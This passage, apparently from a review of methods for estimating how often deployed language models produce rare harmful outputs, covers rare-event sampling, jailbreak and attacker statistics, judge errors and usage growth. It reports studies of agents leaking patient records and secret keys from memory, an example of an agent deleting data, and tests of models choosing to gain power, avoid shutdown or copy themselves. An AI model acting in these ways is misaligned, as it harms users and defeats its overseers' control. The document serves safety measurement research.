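To find which requests fail and fix them, a developer needs many answers to each request. To reduce the testing needed, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the five-answer test to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked most likely to fail contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Choosing the prompts closest in meaning to known failures worked almost as well for Qwen. The predictions can guide further testing, but averaging the failure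 rate over the chosen prompts would overestimate f unless the analyst corrected for how they were chosen.

### Failures too rare to sample

For failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000, even importance sampling can go badly wrong. Yang and colleagues split its error into two parts. For a failure probability p and N answers,

variance of the estimate / p² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the altered model's answers that are failures, and D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of the different ways of failing. If r is 0.5 and D is zero, 100 answers give a typical error of 10%. If D is 100, getting the same error takes about 20,000 answers.

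An evaluator can measure r easily but may badly underestimate D. If the altered model almost never produces a kind of failure that the original model does, the sample will probably contain no example of it. The estimate will then be too low, but the weights in the sample may look stable and give no sign of the error.

Three other methods published in 2026 make rare failures more frequent. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the sampler starts from one answer, cuts it off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual values of a numerical score, such as how hard the text is to read. Repeating this many times produces a *Markov chain* of answers. The analyst combines chains biased to different degrees to estimate how often the original model would produce each score.

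Yang and colleagues' method, *iterative unalignment*, changes the model's weights in small steps. Each step increases a signal that is linked to the failure but need not define it, and penalises the altered model for moving too far from the original. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command. Importance sampling from the final model then gives an estimate of the original model's probability of failure.

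Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare two versions of a model, one from before a round of safety training and one from after it. The difference between their token probabilities shows what the training changed. ALE reverses this change and then goes further in the same direction until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast the logarithm of the rate is changing, then follows a straight line back to the real model. If P* is the rate at the measured point, s the slope and d the distance back,

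estimated rate = P* × exp(−d × s)

Estimating the slope doesn't require a second measurement, because the token probabilities show how much more or less likely each sampled failure becomes as the amplification changes. But an error in the slope has a larger effect on the estimate as the distance d increases. In the main example d is 5.5, so a slope that is wrong by 0.2 changes the estimate by a factor of three.

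| Method | What it assumes | Evidence for its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Access to the weights, and steering that brings out the original model's own failures | Direct samples of 10,000 answers, with a lowest non-zero rate of 1 in 10,000 |
| Markov chains | A numerical score for each answer, and a chain that reaches every important kind of failure | Direct sampling from a small model trained on children's stories, with no safety failures |
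| Iterative unalignment | Access to the weights, and a signal that covers all the main ways to fail | Over 300 events with independently estimated rates, down to 1 in a billion |
| ALE | Token probabilities from two versions, and a nearly straight line between the measured point and the target | Direct counts for 41 failure rates, down to a few in 100,000 |

Iterative unalignment has the strongest evidence at very low rates, but mostly for artificial events. In the main tests, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. Yang and colleagues could estimate the true rate of such an event from the probability the model gave that token at each step, even if the token never appeared. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training it requires. Estimates from 128 answers by GPT-2 Small,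 an old and very small model, still had a 95th-percentile error of about a factor of 16 on average. Yang and colleagues also tried the Markov chain method on some of their events, and it found no cases of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

ALE has been tested on a more practical problem, security flaws in computer code. Reichherzer and colleagues got 37 of their 41 estimates within a factor of three of the direct count, using about 1,000 labelled answers for each measured point. Importance sampling on the same tasks was slightly more accurate for short expressions, where failures took a single form. For one longer function, it gave rates 60 to 80 times too low, because the amplified model had written none of the failing programs seen in the direct count. ALE's estimate for that function was 31% too high, but its estimate for an earlier version of the model was five times too high, and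 on another function it was eight times too low.

Failures this rare often have little effect on f. If 9,990 of the chat service's risky requests each had a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, together they would add one harmful response every thousand days, compared with nine a day from the ten badly handled requests. The methods matter more when every request has a very low failure probability, or when a single failure could be disastrous, as with an agent that can delete a company's database.

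### What counts as a failure

The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows this with 100 answers to each of 90 AIR-Bench prompts. Its method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, is based on the stress tests that engineers use to find faults in electronics. The tester repeats each prompt many times, sometimes under conditions such as a higher temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), and estimates a failure rate per answer.

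The strict definition covers only harmful content. The medium definition adds answers that don't explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if they give no harmful help. The broad definition also includes gibberish. The table gives the expected number of incidents in 100,000 requests like those in the test, at temperature zero.

| Definition | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
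| Strict | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Broad | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma never produced gibberish but often failed to refuse clearly, while 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish. For the same answers and the same volume, GPT-OSS looks more than 11 times safer than Gemma under one definition and 2.5 times safer under another.

The harm probability h has to match the definition of failure used for f. Suppose only Gemma's strictly harmful answers can cause harm, and one in 10,000 of them does. Under the medium definition, h would have to be about 1 in 36,000 to keep the event rate the same. Combining the medium f with the strict h would overestimate the event rate by a factor of 3.6. For GPT-OSS, combining the broad f with the strict h would overestimate it by a factor of 6.2.

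Broadwater also argues from the results that ordinary benchmarks hide such differences. With three answers per prompt, the two models scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But the same scoring rule applied to the 100-answer data gives only about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Collecting more answers to the same prompts shouldn't change the expected average, as the results for Qwen and Gemma on the larger AIR-Bench set illustrate. Some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in the grading, probably explains much of the drop.

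### Errors by the judge

All these estimates rely on a judge, usually another language model, to identify which answers are failures. As with the detectors used on real traffic, false positives matter most when failures are rare, and importance sampling doesn't remove them. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need to run it on about 300,000 harmless answers without it flagging any.

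Importance sampling also magnifies the judge's individual mistakes. Suppose the original model gives the same short refusal 90% of the time, and the altered copy gives it 30% of the time. Each refusal then has a weight of 3. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers, this adds 3/500, or 0.6%, to the estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the added error is 60 times that rate.

Human checks of the judges have been small. Broadwater reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels. Even if all 100 were right, the rule of three means that up to 3% of all labels could be wrong, which is more than GPT-OSS's strict failure rate of 1.3%. He says the results depend most on the boundary between a safe answer and a missing refusal. Relabeling every missing-refusal answer as safe would cut Gemma's medium rate from 19.5% to 5.4%.

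In the other AIR-Bench study, one of the two researchers graded 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80% of them. The researcher counted 81% of the answers the judge flagged as failures, and the judge caught 76% of the failures the researcher found. These percentages imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable answers, or 16%. Its false-positive rate on the whole benchmark must be lower, because it flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's answers and 0.63% of Gemma's. The 200 answers must have been a different mix from the benchmark as a whole, so Broadwater and Broadwater's error rates can't be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the totals.

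An analyst can include judge error in the uncertainty factor for f. Suppose the chat service's factor of 5 left it out, and the analyst believes the judge could independently be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. Including judge error raises the uncertainty factor for f from 5 to 7 and the combined factor for the event rate from 84 to 96. The combined factor rises only slightly because the harm probability still accounts for more than half of the variance.

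## How the estimate changes with usage volume

In λ = V × b × f × h, doubling the usage volume V doubles the event rate λ. People who warn about rare AI failures often also argue that, with enough use, any failure that can happen almost certainly will. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that appears ineffective after thousands of attempts in a test but works after a million attempts in real use.

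If each interaction has probability p of ending in the event, the chance of at least one event in n interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. For the chat service, where p is one in a trillion, the chance passes 95% after three trillion messages, or just over eight years at the service's present volume.

The argument assumes that p and the mix of requests stay constant, that interactions are independent, and that nobody repairs the system after the first event. None of these assumptions is exactly true of a real service.

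### Constant probability, and agents that remember

A probability can stay above zero forever without making the event nearly certain. If the chat service's volume stays the same but safety work halves the failure probability every year, the expected number of events over all future time is 0.365 / ln 2, or 0.53, and the chance that the event ever happens is only 41%.

The probability can also rise with use, even if the model and the requests stay the same. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that store notes from earlier tasks and look them up later. In one example, which involves no attack on the system, an assistant at a medical practice stores details of a diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and includes them in its reply.

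To isolate the effect of memory, the team filled the agent's memory with the first 200 interactions of a series, then the first 400, and so on, and asked the same 40 questions at each stage without storing the answers. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable to something in the memory. Counting failures over time wouldn't have isolated the effect. When the team ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations also increased for a version without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

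The violation rate generally rose as the memory filled for designs that search widely through old notes, reaching 30% to 50% in two invented settings, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a design that favours recent material. Shuffling the order of the stored interactions weakened the rise for some designs but didn't remove it, so the accumulated content seems to be the main cause.

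These percentages can't be used as f, because the team chose questions on which at least one agent had failed in a pilot run. The judge, a language model, also reported too many violations. In a sample, a human reviewer confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-related violations it reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every stage and so can't create a trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe answers written with memory and only 5% of those written without it, so it might make more mistakes as the memory grows.

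In a second experiment, the team gave coding agents access to files containing unique passwords and keys, then searched everything the agents wrote for those strings, which required no judge. Leaks increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so a rate of 10% means two leaks, but the consistent direction supports the first result.

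For agents with memory, f probably depends on how long people have been using them, so a test on fresh agents may underestimate it. These agents also violate the assumption that failures are independent, since what happens in one task can cause a failure in a later one.

### Independence

Calculating the chance of at least one event requires assuming that interactions are independent, which the expected count doesn't require. Interactions can be dependent because attempts are clustered, and also because they all go to the same model, whose true failure probability nobody knows.

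Suppose an analyst believes there is a 10% chance that the chat service's p is 1 in 100 billion and a 90% chance that the event is impossible. The average is one in a trillion, as before, and the expected count over ten years is still 3.65. But the chance of at least one event in those ten years is 10%, compared with 97% if p is known to be one in a trillion. More use can't raise the 10% figure, because there is a 90% chance that the event is impossible. The argument that everything eventually happens requires p to be above zero, and p could be zero even when the estimate is above zero.

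### The mix of requests

Usage volume affects the event rate through V × b, the number of risky requests. If new users of the chat service sent only harmless messages, doubling V would halve b and the event rate wouldn't change.

The mix of requests to ChatGPT changes. People use it for a broader range of tasks over time and its user base is becoming more global, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Its business users roughly quadrupled to more than nine million between September 2025 and February 2026, while total weekly users rose by less than a third, according to *ChatGPT chạm mốc 900 triệu người dùng*, a news report in Vietnam's Báo Hà Tĩnh. These figures don't show whether risky requests are becoming a larger or smaller share of the total.

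Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so changes in wording also matter. Williams and colleagues warn that world events, the seasons, and new tools connected to a chatbot can make future conversations differ from the ones they replayed, so their forecasts apply only to traffic like the sample.

Older measurements also predict future results less accurately in other kinds of testing. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, grouped test questions by date and gave them to the same models. Two GPT-5.6 models were less accurate on more recent questions about scientific citations and more accurate on more recent questions about the news. On a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation aged from one month to twelve.

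Thomas and colleagues found that, across 19 open models and 12 datasets, using only the latest year's score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. They measured accuracy rather than safety, so estimates of failure rates on risky requests may go out of date faster or more slowly. The result is still a reason to estimate b and f from recent traffic.

### Repair after an event

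A repair made after the first event doesn't change the chance of at least one event, but it can greatly reduce the expected number. At constant volume, the chat service would have 3.65 expected events in ten years. If the developer halved the failure probability after each event, the expected number would be about two. If the first repair removed the problem completely, no second event could occur, so the expected number would equal the chance of at least one event, 0.97.

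Repairs can also begin earlier. With a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, the chat service averages 10,000 harmful responses per harmful event, and any of those responses could alert the developer. But someone has to notice the failure and diagnose it correctly.

### Growth in use

The interval T = 1/λ assumes constant volume. Suppose instead that volume grows exponentially at a rate g, so that after a time t it is V × exp(gt). If b, f and h stay the same, the event rate grows equally fast, and the expected number of events by time t is

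(λ/g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Setting this equal to 1 and replacing λ with 1/T gives the time at which the expected count reaches one:

t = ln(1 + gT) / g

If the chat service's volume doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.693 a year. T is 1,000 days, or 2.74 years, so t = ln(2.90) / 0.693 = 1.54 years, or about 560 days. As with constant volume, the chance of at least one event by then is 63%. The chance passes 50% after 442 days, compared with 693 days without growth.

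If the base rate were ten times lower, the expected number of events would take 10,000 days to reach one at today's usage volume, but about 1,580 days with growth in usage.

| Growth in volume per year | Time to one expected event | With a base rate ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | 10,000 days |
| 30% | 750 days | 2,930 days |
| 100% (doubling) | 560 days | 1,580 days |
| 300% (quadrupling) | 410 days | 960 days |

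Growth in usage weakens the effect of b because higher volume soon makes up for a lower base rate. If volume doubles every year, it grows tenfold in 3.3 years, so for very rare events, each further tenfold cut in b adds about 3.3 years to the interval. The same is true of f and h. With yearly doubling, the 90% range of the chat service's interval narrows from between 12 days and 230 years to between 12 days and 7.3 years.

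The upper end of that range requires growth that may be unsustainable. After 7.3 years of doubling, the service would handle 160 billion messages a day, about 20 for every person on Earth. Analysts who use the formula over long periods should check the volume it implies and assume slower growth once most potential users have joined.

A lower base rate still prevents the same share of the harm when usage grows. With yearly doubling, it reduces the expected number of events by day 1,580 from ten to one. Growth shrinks the elasticity of the waiting time with respect to b in magnitude, from −1 to about −0.6 for the chat service, but the elasticity of the expected count over any fixed period stays at 1.

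Growth also makes usage volume a much larger source of uncertainty. V accounted for only 1% of the variance in the chat service's current rate. But over ten years, the expected count is 3.65 with no growth, 18 with growth of 30% a year and 539 with yearly doubling. The last two counts differ by a factor of 30, which is as large as the uncertainty factor for h.

The formula also works if the other inputs change exponentially, because their growth rates add. If the failure probability of agents doubled every year as their memories filled, and volume doubled too, the event rate would quadruple every year and the time to one expected event would be about 410 days. If the developer instead halved the failure probability every year, the two effects would cancel and the time would still be 1,000 days. If the event rate shrinks fast enough, with g at or below −1/T, the expected count never reaches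 one.

### What outsiders know about usage

ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 900 million a year later, an increase of 125%, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. By late July 2026 it was approaching a billion, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), so growth since February had slowed to a little under 30% a year. OpenAI had the best data on ChatGPT's growth but still misjudged it, expecting to reach a billion seven months earlier.

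Smaller services can grow much faster. Monthly users of Anthropic's Claude app rose about 640% in a year, to 56 million, while ChatGPT's rose 62%. These are outside estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower, cited in the Bulgarian news report *Най-бързо в историята*.

Published figures can look alike and measure different things. Three counts of OpenAI's users reached or approached a billion in 2026:

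| Date | Count | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1 billion a month | The ChatGPT app | Sensor Tower's estimate |
| Late July | Nearly 1 billion a week | ChatGPT | Company data obtained by The Information, a news site |
| 1 August | More than 1 billion "active users" | All OpenAI products, including its coding tool Codex | OpenAI's announcement |

*OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*, a Bulgarian report from Business Novinite, gives the scope of the August count.

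None of these counts measures V in messages. If a billion weekly users each sent 25 messages a week, the average implied by the figures for mid-2025, they would send about 3.6 billion a day. The average may have risen since then. People send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). Some of that increase might come from light users leaving. If the average for all users were 50% higher than in mid-2025, the total would be 5.4 billion a day.

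An outsider can therefore probably estimate ChatGPT's message volume to within a factor of two. Business use is harder to estimate because the usage data in OpenAI's June report cover only individual plans. V is therefore much less certain for a risk that arises mainly in business software.

### Forecasting the riskiest request

As a service receives more requests, some will be riskier than any in the developer's test. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to predict how risky the riskiest requests will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They call a request's failure probability its *elicitation probability*.

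The method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics concerned with record values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent values approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the type called a *Gumbel distribution*, partly by analogy with the regular way in which a language model's errors shrink as training continues. Their forecast has five steps:

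1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test requests.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate for each the share S of requests that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points, ln S = A − Bψ, where A and B are constants.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there, (A + ln n)/B, is the forecast for the riskiest of n requests, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

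The line implies that −ln p falls as a power of n, where p is the elicitation probability that one in n requests meets or exceeds. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 risky requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. As n rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent of p shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 requests (a probability of about 1 in 460) and −1.8 for 100,000 (about 1 in 60).

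| Requests received | Forecast for the riskiest request | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00013 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 1.3 |

Estimates of how often a harm will recur should use the last column, the expected number of harmful responses, which grows in proportion to the number of requests and assumes one answer to each. The middle column can't be multiplied by volume because it gives the probability p that a single request, the riskiest one, succeeds, and its growth slows as p approaches 1. Between 100,000 and a million requests, the expected number of harmful responses rises tenfold, but the riskiest request becomes only about four times as likely to succeed.

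The shape of the tail still affects f. If the line holds for all requests in this example, over 90% of the expected harmful responses come from requests rarer than one in 1,000. A developer who averaged the probabilities of the 1,000 test requests would typically underestimate f by a factor of about eight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse wrote 100,000 requests on each. The team used token probabilities to calculate how likely a target model was to give one particular harmful answer, without sampling any answers. They then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

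The new method was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, a factor of 250, for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The new method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors must involve tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and outcome was less than 0.02. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

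Larger tests helped. With 100 test requests, the typical error for the riskiest of 10,000 was 2.2 orders of magnitude, and with 1,000 it was 1.3. Jones and colleagues also forecast two other quantities:

- The share of requests whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six, even though no such request had appeared in the test set. The simpler method was off by more than three orders of magnitude.
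- The *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one harmful response when each of n requests gets one answer. Forecasts from 1,000 requests for up to 500,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

Aggregate risk is the closest to the quantity needed to estimate recurrence, and it could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed. The error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 20, so such a forecast would leave more uncertainty in f than the factor of 5 assumed for the chat service.

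A model can give the same harmful information in many different sentences, so in a smaller test the team sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each request and checked them for a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but this test covered a much narrower range of probabilities, since a few hundred answers are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. When the riskiest request's probability rose above 50% only after the test, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

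The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had tried to provoke. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of them led the model to choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probability for the worst instructions was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model may behave differently in a real task than its answers to such questions suggest.

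The tests covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as the evaluation contained. The chat service receives 3.65 million risky requests a year, so a forecast from 1,000 of them would have to cover 3,650 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue at larger volumes, but they didn't have the resources to check it on millions or billions of requests.

### When real requests differ from the test

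Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and the later requests from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for it, but they leave the effect of such changes on their forecasts to future work.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. If a rare kind of request is missing from the test, the forecast reflects only the common kinds. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

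They also tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection, where the unwanted behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, whereas Jones and colleagues' main forecasts were more often too high than too low. The difference may be because a single model wrote all of Jones and colleagues' requests from similar instructions, while real users send more varied ones.

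The forecast became less accurate when the test was deliberately limited to the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password, while the deployment contained the other kinds. The average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error on the logarithmic scale roughly doubled.

Checking that test requests resemble real traffic overall doesn't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by common statistical measures while their riskiest requests differ by any amount. In the proof, the deployment contains one extra kind of request that makes up 2/N of the total, where N is the number of requests received. For the chat service, that kind would arrive about twice a year, which hardly changes any average but can determine the worst case.

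They address this by fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest requests follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. It worked nearly as well under the deliberate shift when the training included examples of the shifted requests. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models.

A simpler precaution is to forecast for a larger volume, if the developer can put an upper bound on the shift. If requests above any high risk score are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, the developer can forecast for ten times the expected volume. In the example with 1,000 test requests, a developer expecting 10,000 requests would plan for a riskiest request that succeeds 1.7% of the time instead of 0.22%. This allows for known kinds of request becoming more common, but no multiple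 of the volume is enough for a kind that the test could never have included.

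## Misuse intensity: how many people try, and how often

Risky requests usually increase as use grows, but the same number of requests can come from very different groups of people. *Misuse intensity* describes how many people attempt misuse, how often each of them tries, and how concentrated the attempts are. The base rate b doesn't measure any of this, because it is calculated only from requests. The chat service's 10,000 risky requests a day could come from 10,000 people who each ask once, or from ten people who each ask 1,000 times.

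Ten people who each ask 1,000 times and 10,000 people who each ask once produce the same event rate if the failure probability f and the harm probability h are the same for both groups, but they probably differ. Someone who asks 1,000 times can change the request after every refusal, and seems more likely to act on an answer than someone who asks once out of curiosity. The company can also stop the ten people by closing ten accounts.

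Let η be the share of users who attempt misuse in a given period. As in the earlier conversion from users to messages, b is η times the average number of attempts per misuser, divided by the average number of messages per user.

At 25 messages per user a week, the chat service has 280 million weekly users and receives 70,000 risky requests a week. If each request comes from a different person, η is 1 in 4,000. If ten people send them all, η is 1 in 28 million. An analyst who knows only b therefore can't tell whether the service has ten misusers or 70,000.

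### How concentrated use is in public chat logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) searched *WildChat*, their public collection of conversations, for seven jailbreak prompts that people had copied from the internet, and found 9,845 uses. These came from between 531 and 1,297 IP addresses, depending on how many addresses used more than one of the prompts. That is between 1 in 390 and 1 in 160 of all the addresses in the collection.

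| | Prompt with the most uses | Prompt with the most users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 211 | 531 |
| Uses | 3,903 | 2,337 |
| Uses per user | 18.5 | 4.4 |
| Share of uses with a flagged response | 62% | 16% |
| Flagged responses | about 2,400 | about 370 |

The 211 users in the middle column received nearly half of the flagged responses to the seven prompts. Counting people would make the prompt in the right-hand column look like the bigger problem, although it led to less than a sixth as many flagged responses. The high success rate in the middle column suggests that many people repeated the prompt because it worked, not because the model kept refusing.

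These figures don't give a value of η for serious misuse. In WildChat, 89% of the user messages that one of the two detectors flagged as toxic were sexual. The service also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to get around ChatGPT's rules. On the other hand, a search for seven known prompts misses people who wrote their own.

Other kinds of use can be even more concentrated. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that 2% of the WildChat users who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations in English. Fiction made up 34% of all English conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. Writing stories isn't misuse, but if risky requests to the chat service were equally concentrated, 2% of the misusers would send 8,000 of the 10,000 daily requests. Each of these heavy misusers would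 send about 200 times as many requests as each of the others, and b would fall by 80% if the heavy misusers left.

Measuring concentration requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, so a person who writes from home and from a library looks like two light users, and a family sharing one connection looks like one heavy user. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state that sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, treats its results on individual WildChat users with caution because addresses identify people far less reliably than the account logins and cookies in its other dataset, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

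A share measured on one service may also be wrong for another. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot services, about 3% to 4% of conversations with the search service Perplexity were toxic, compared with 11% to 13% for xAI's Grok. Toxic language is only loosely related to misuse, but it is easy to detect, and a threefold difference in it is a reason to use a wide range for an η taken from another service.

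### Combining ordinary users and misusers

Ordinary users can also receive harmful responses, for example when a model gives bad medical advice. A *mixture model* adds the two groups together. If r₀ is the probability of a harmful response in one turn (a message and its answer) for an ordinary user and r₁ is the probability for a misuser, then

probability per turn = (1 − η) × r₀ + η × r₁

Suppose r₀ is 1 in 10 million and r₁ is 1 in 100. The two groups contribute equally when η is about 1 in 100,000, because a misuser's turn is 100,000 times as likely to produce a harmful response. The table uses the chat service's billion messages a day, but these rates come from a separate, invented example.

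| Share of misusers, η | Harmful responses a day, ordinary users | Harmful responses a day, misusers | Elasticity to η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

The elasticity is almost exactly the misusers' share of the total. Doubling the number of misusers raises the total by 9% when η is 1 in a million and by 91% when η is 1 in 10,000. In the first case, the developer would prevent more harmful responses by reducing ordinary mistakes.

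Uncertainty about η therefore has a lopsided effect. If the median estimate of η is 1 in 100,000 and the uncertainty factor is 100, the low end of the range halves the total and the high end multiplies it by 50. A single uncertainty factor can't describe this range, as it could if the total were a pure product.

The formula also assumes that misusers send as many messages as other people. If they send ten times as many, a share of 1 in a million users has about the same effect as 1 in 100,000 in the table, so η should be a share of turns rather than users. The groups may also differ in how likely a harmful response is to lead to a harmful event. If that probability is ten times as high for misusers, the two groups cause equal numbers of harmful events when η is near 1 in a million.

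### A precise estimate with an assumed share of attackers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, propose a way to estimate how often a model gives a forbidden answer when a fraction η of its users are attackers. They drop the contribution of ordinary users and use

probability per turn ≈ η × success rate of the attacks

The success rate comes from a test in which an automated attacker pursued each of 2,016 requests, 988 of them harmful, for 20 turns against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. A second model judged the answers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time per turn, so with η at 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000.

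SCARCE estimates such probabilities by *subset simulation*, a method from structural engineering that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it splits a probability of 1 in 100,000 into five steps of 1 in 10. At each step, the program keeps the tenth of its samples that are closest to failure and generates more samples like them. Engineers normally have to define "closest to failure" by hand, but SCARCE learns a score from the judge model's internal activations, then uses labelled examples to correct the score's known mistakes.

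For η between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values come from a limited number of attacks, and their uncertainty intervals extend about 27.9% to either side. The small average error therefore means that the method reproduced the reference values well. Wang and colleagues say it should not be taken to mean that the method recovered the exact true values.

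Wang and colleagues assume a value for η, the share of attackers, rather than measuring it. They use the same η in both the estimate and the reference value, so the two would agree equally well if the real share were 100 times smaller. Because the formula has no term for ordinary users, any error in η carries over to the result in full. They describe their model as a rescaling and leave the behaviour of real users to later work, partly because public collections of harmful requests are too small and narrow to represent it.

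The method also becomes harder to use as η falls. Let L be the probability that a harmless sample crosses the score's failure threshold, divided by the same probability for an attack. The relative error from harmless samples is then

((1 − η) / η) × L

When η is 1 in 1,000, an L of 1 in 1,000 roughly doubles the estimate, the same problem that false positives cause for automated detectors. Wang and colleagues tested a second style of attack with η at 1 in 10,000. With 20,000 samples per step, the two best versions of the score gave estimates 45% and 14% too high. With 200,000 samples per step and more rounds, the errors fell to 7% and 2%. These results required new labelled examples for the second style. With the correction from the first style, the larger runs gave estimates about 40% too low.

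### When the same person keeps trying

If every attempt to get a particular piece of harmful help succeeds with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. But θ depends on what the user asks for, and a person who keeps failing has probably asked for something with a low θ. A single value of θ for all requests therefore can't describe a persistent user's chance of success.

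Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a *Beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The chance that N attempts on the same randomly chosen target all fail is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

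Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the first attempt has a 9.1% chance of success. That chance falls to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100.

| Attempts | At least one success, all on the same target | At least one success, a new random target each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
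| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | almost 100% |

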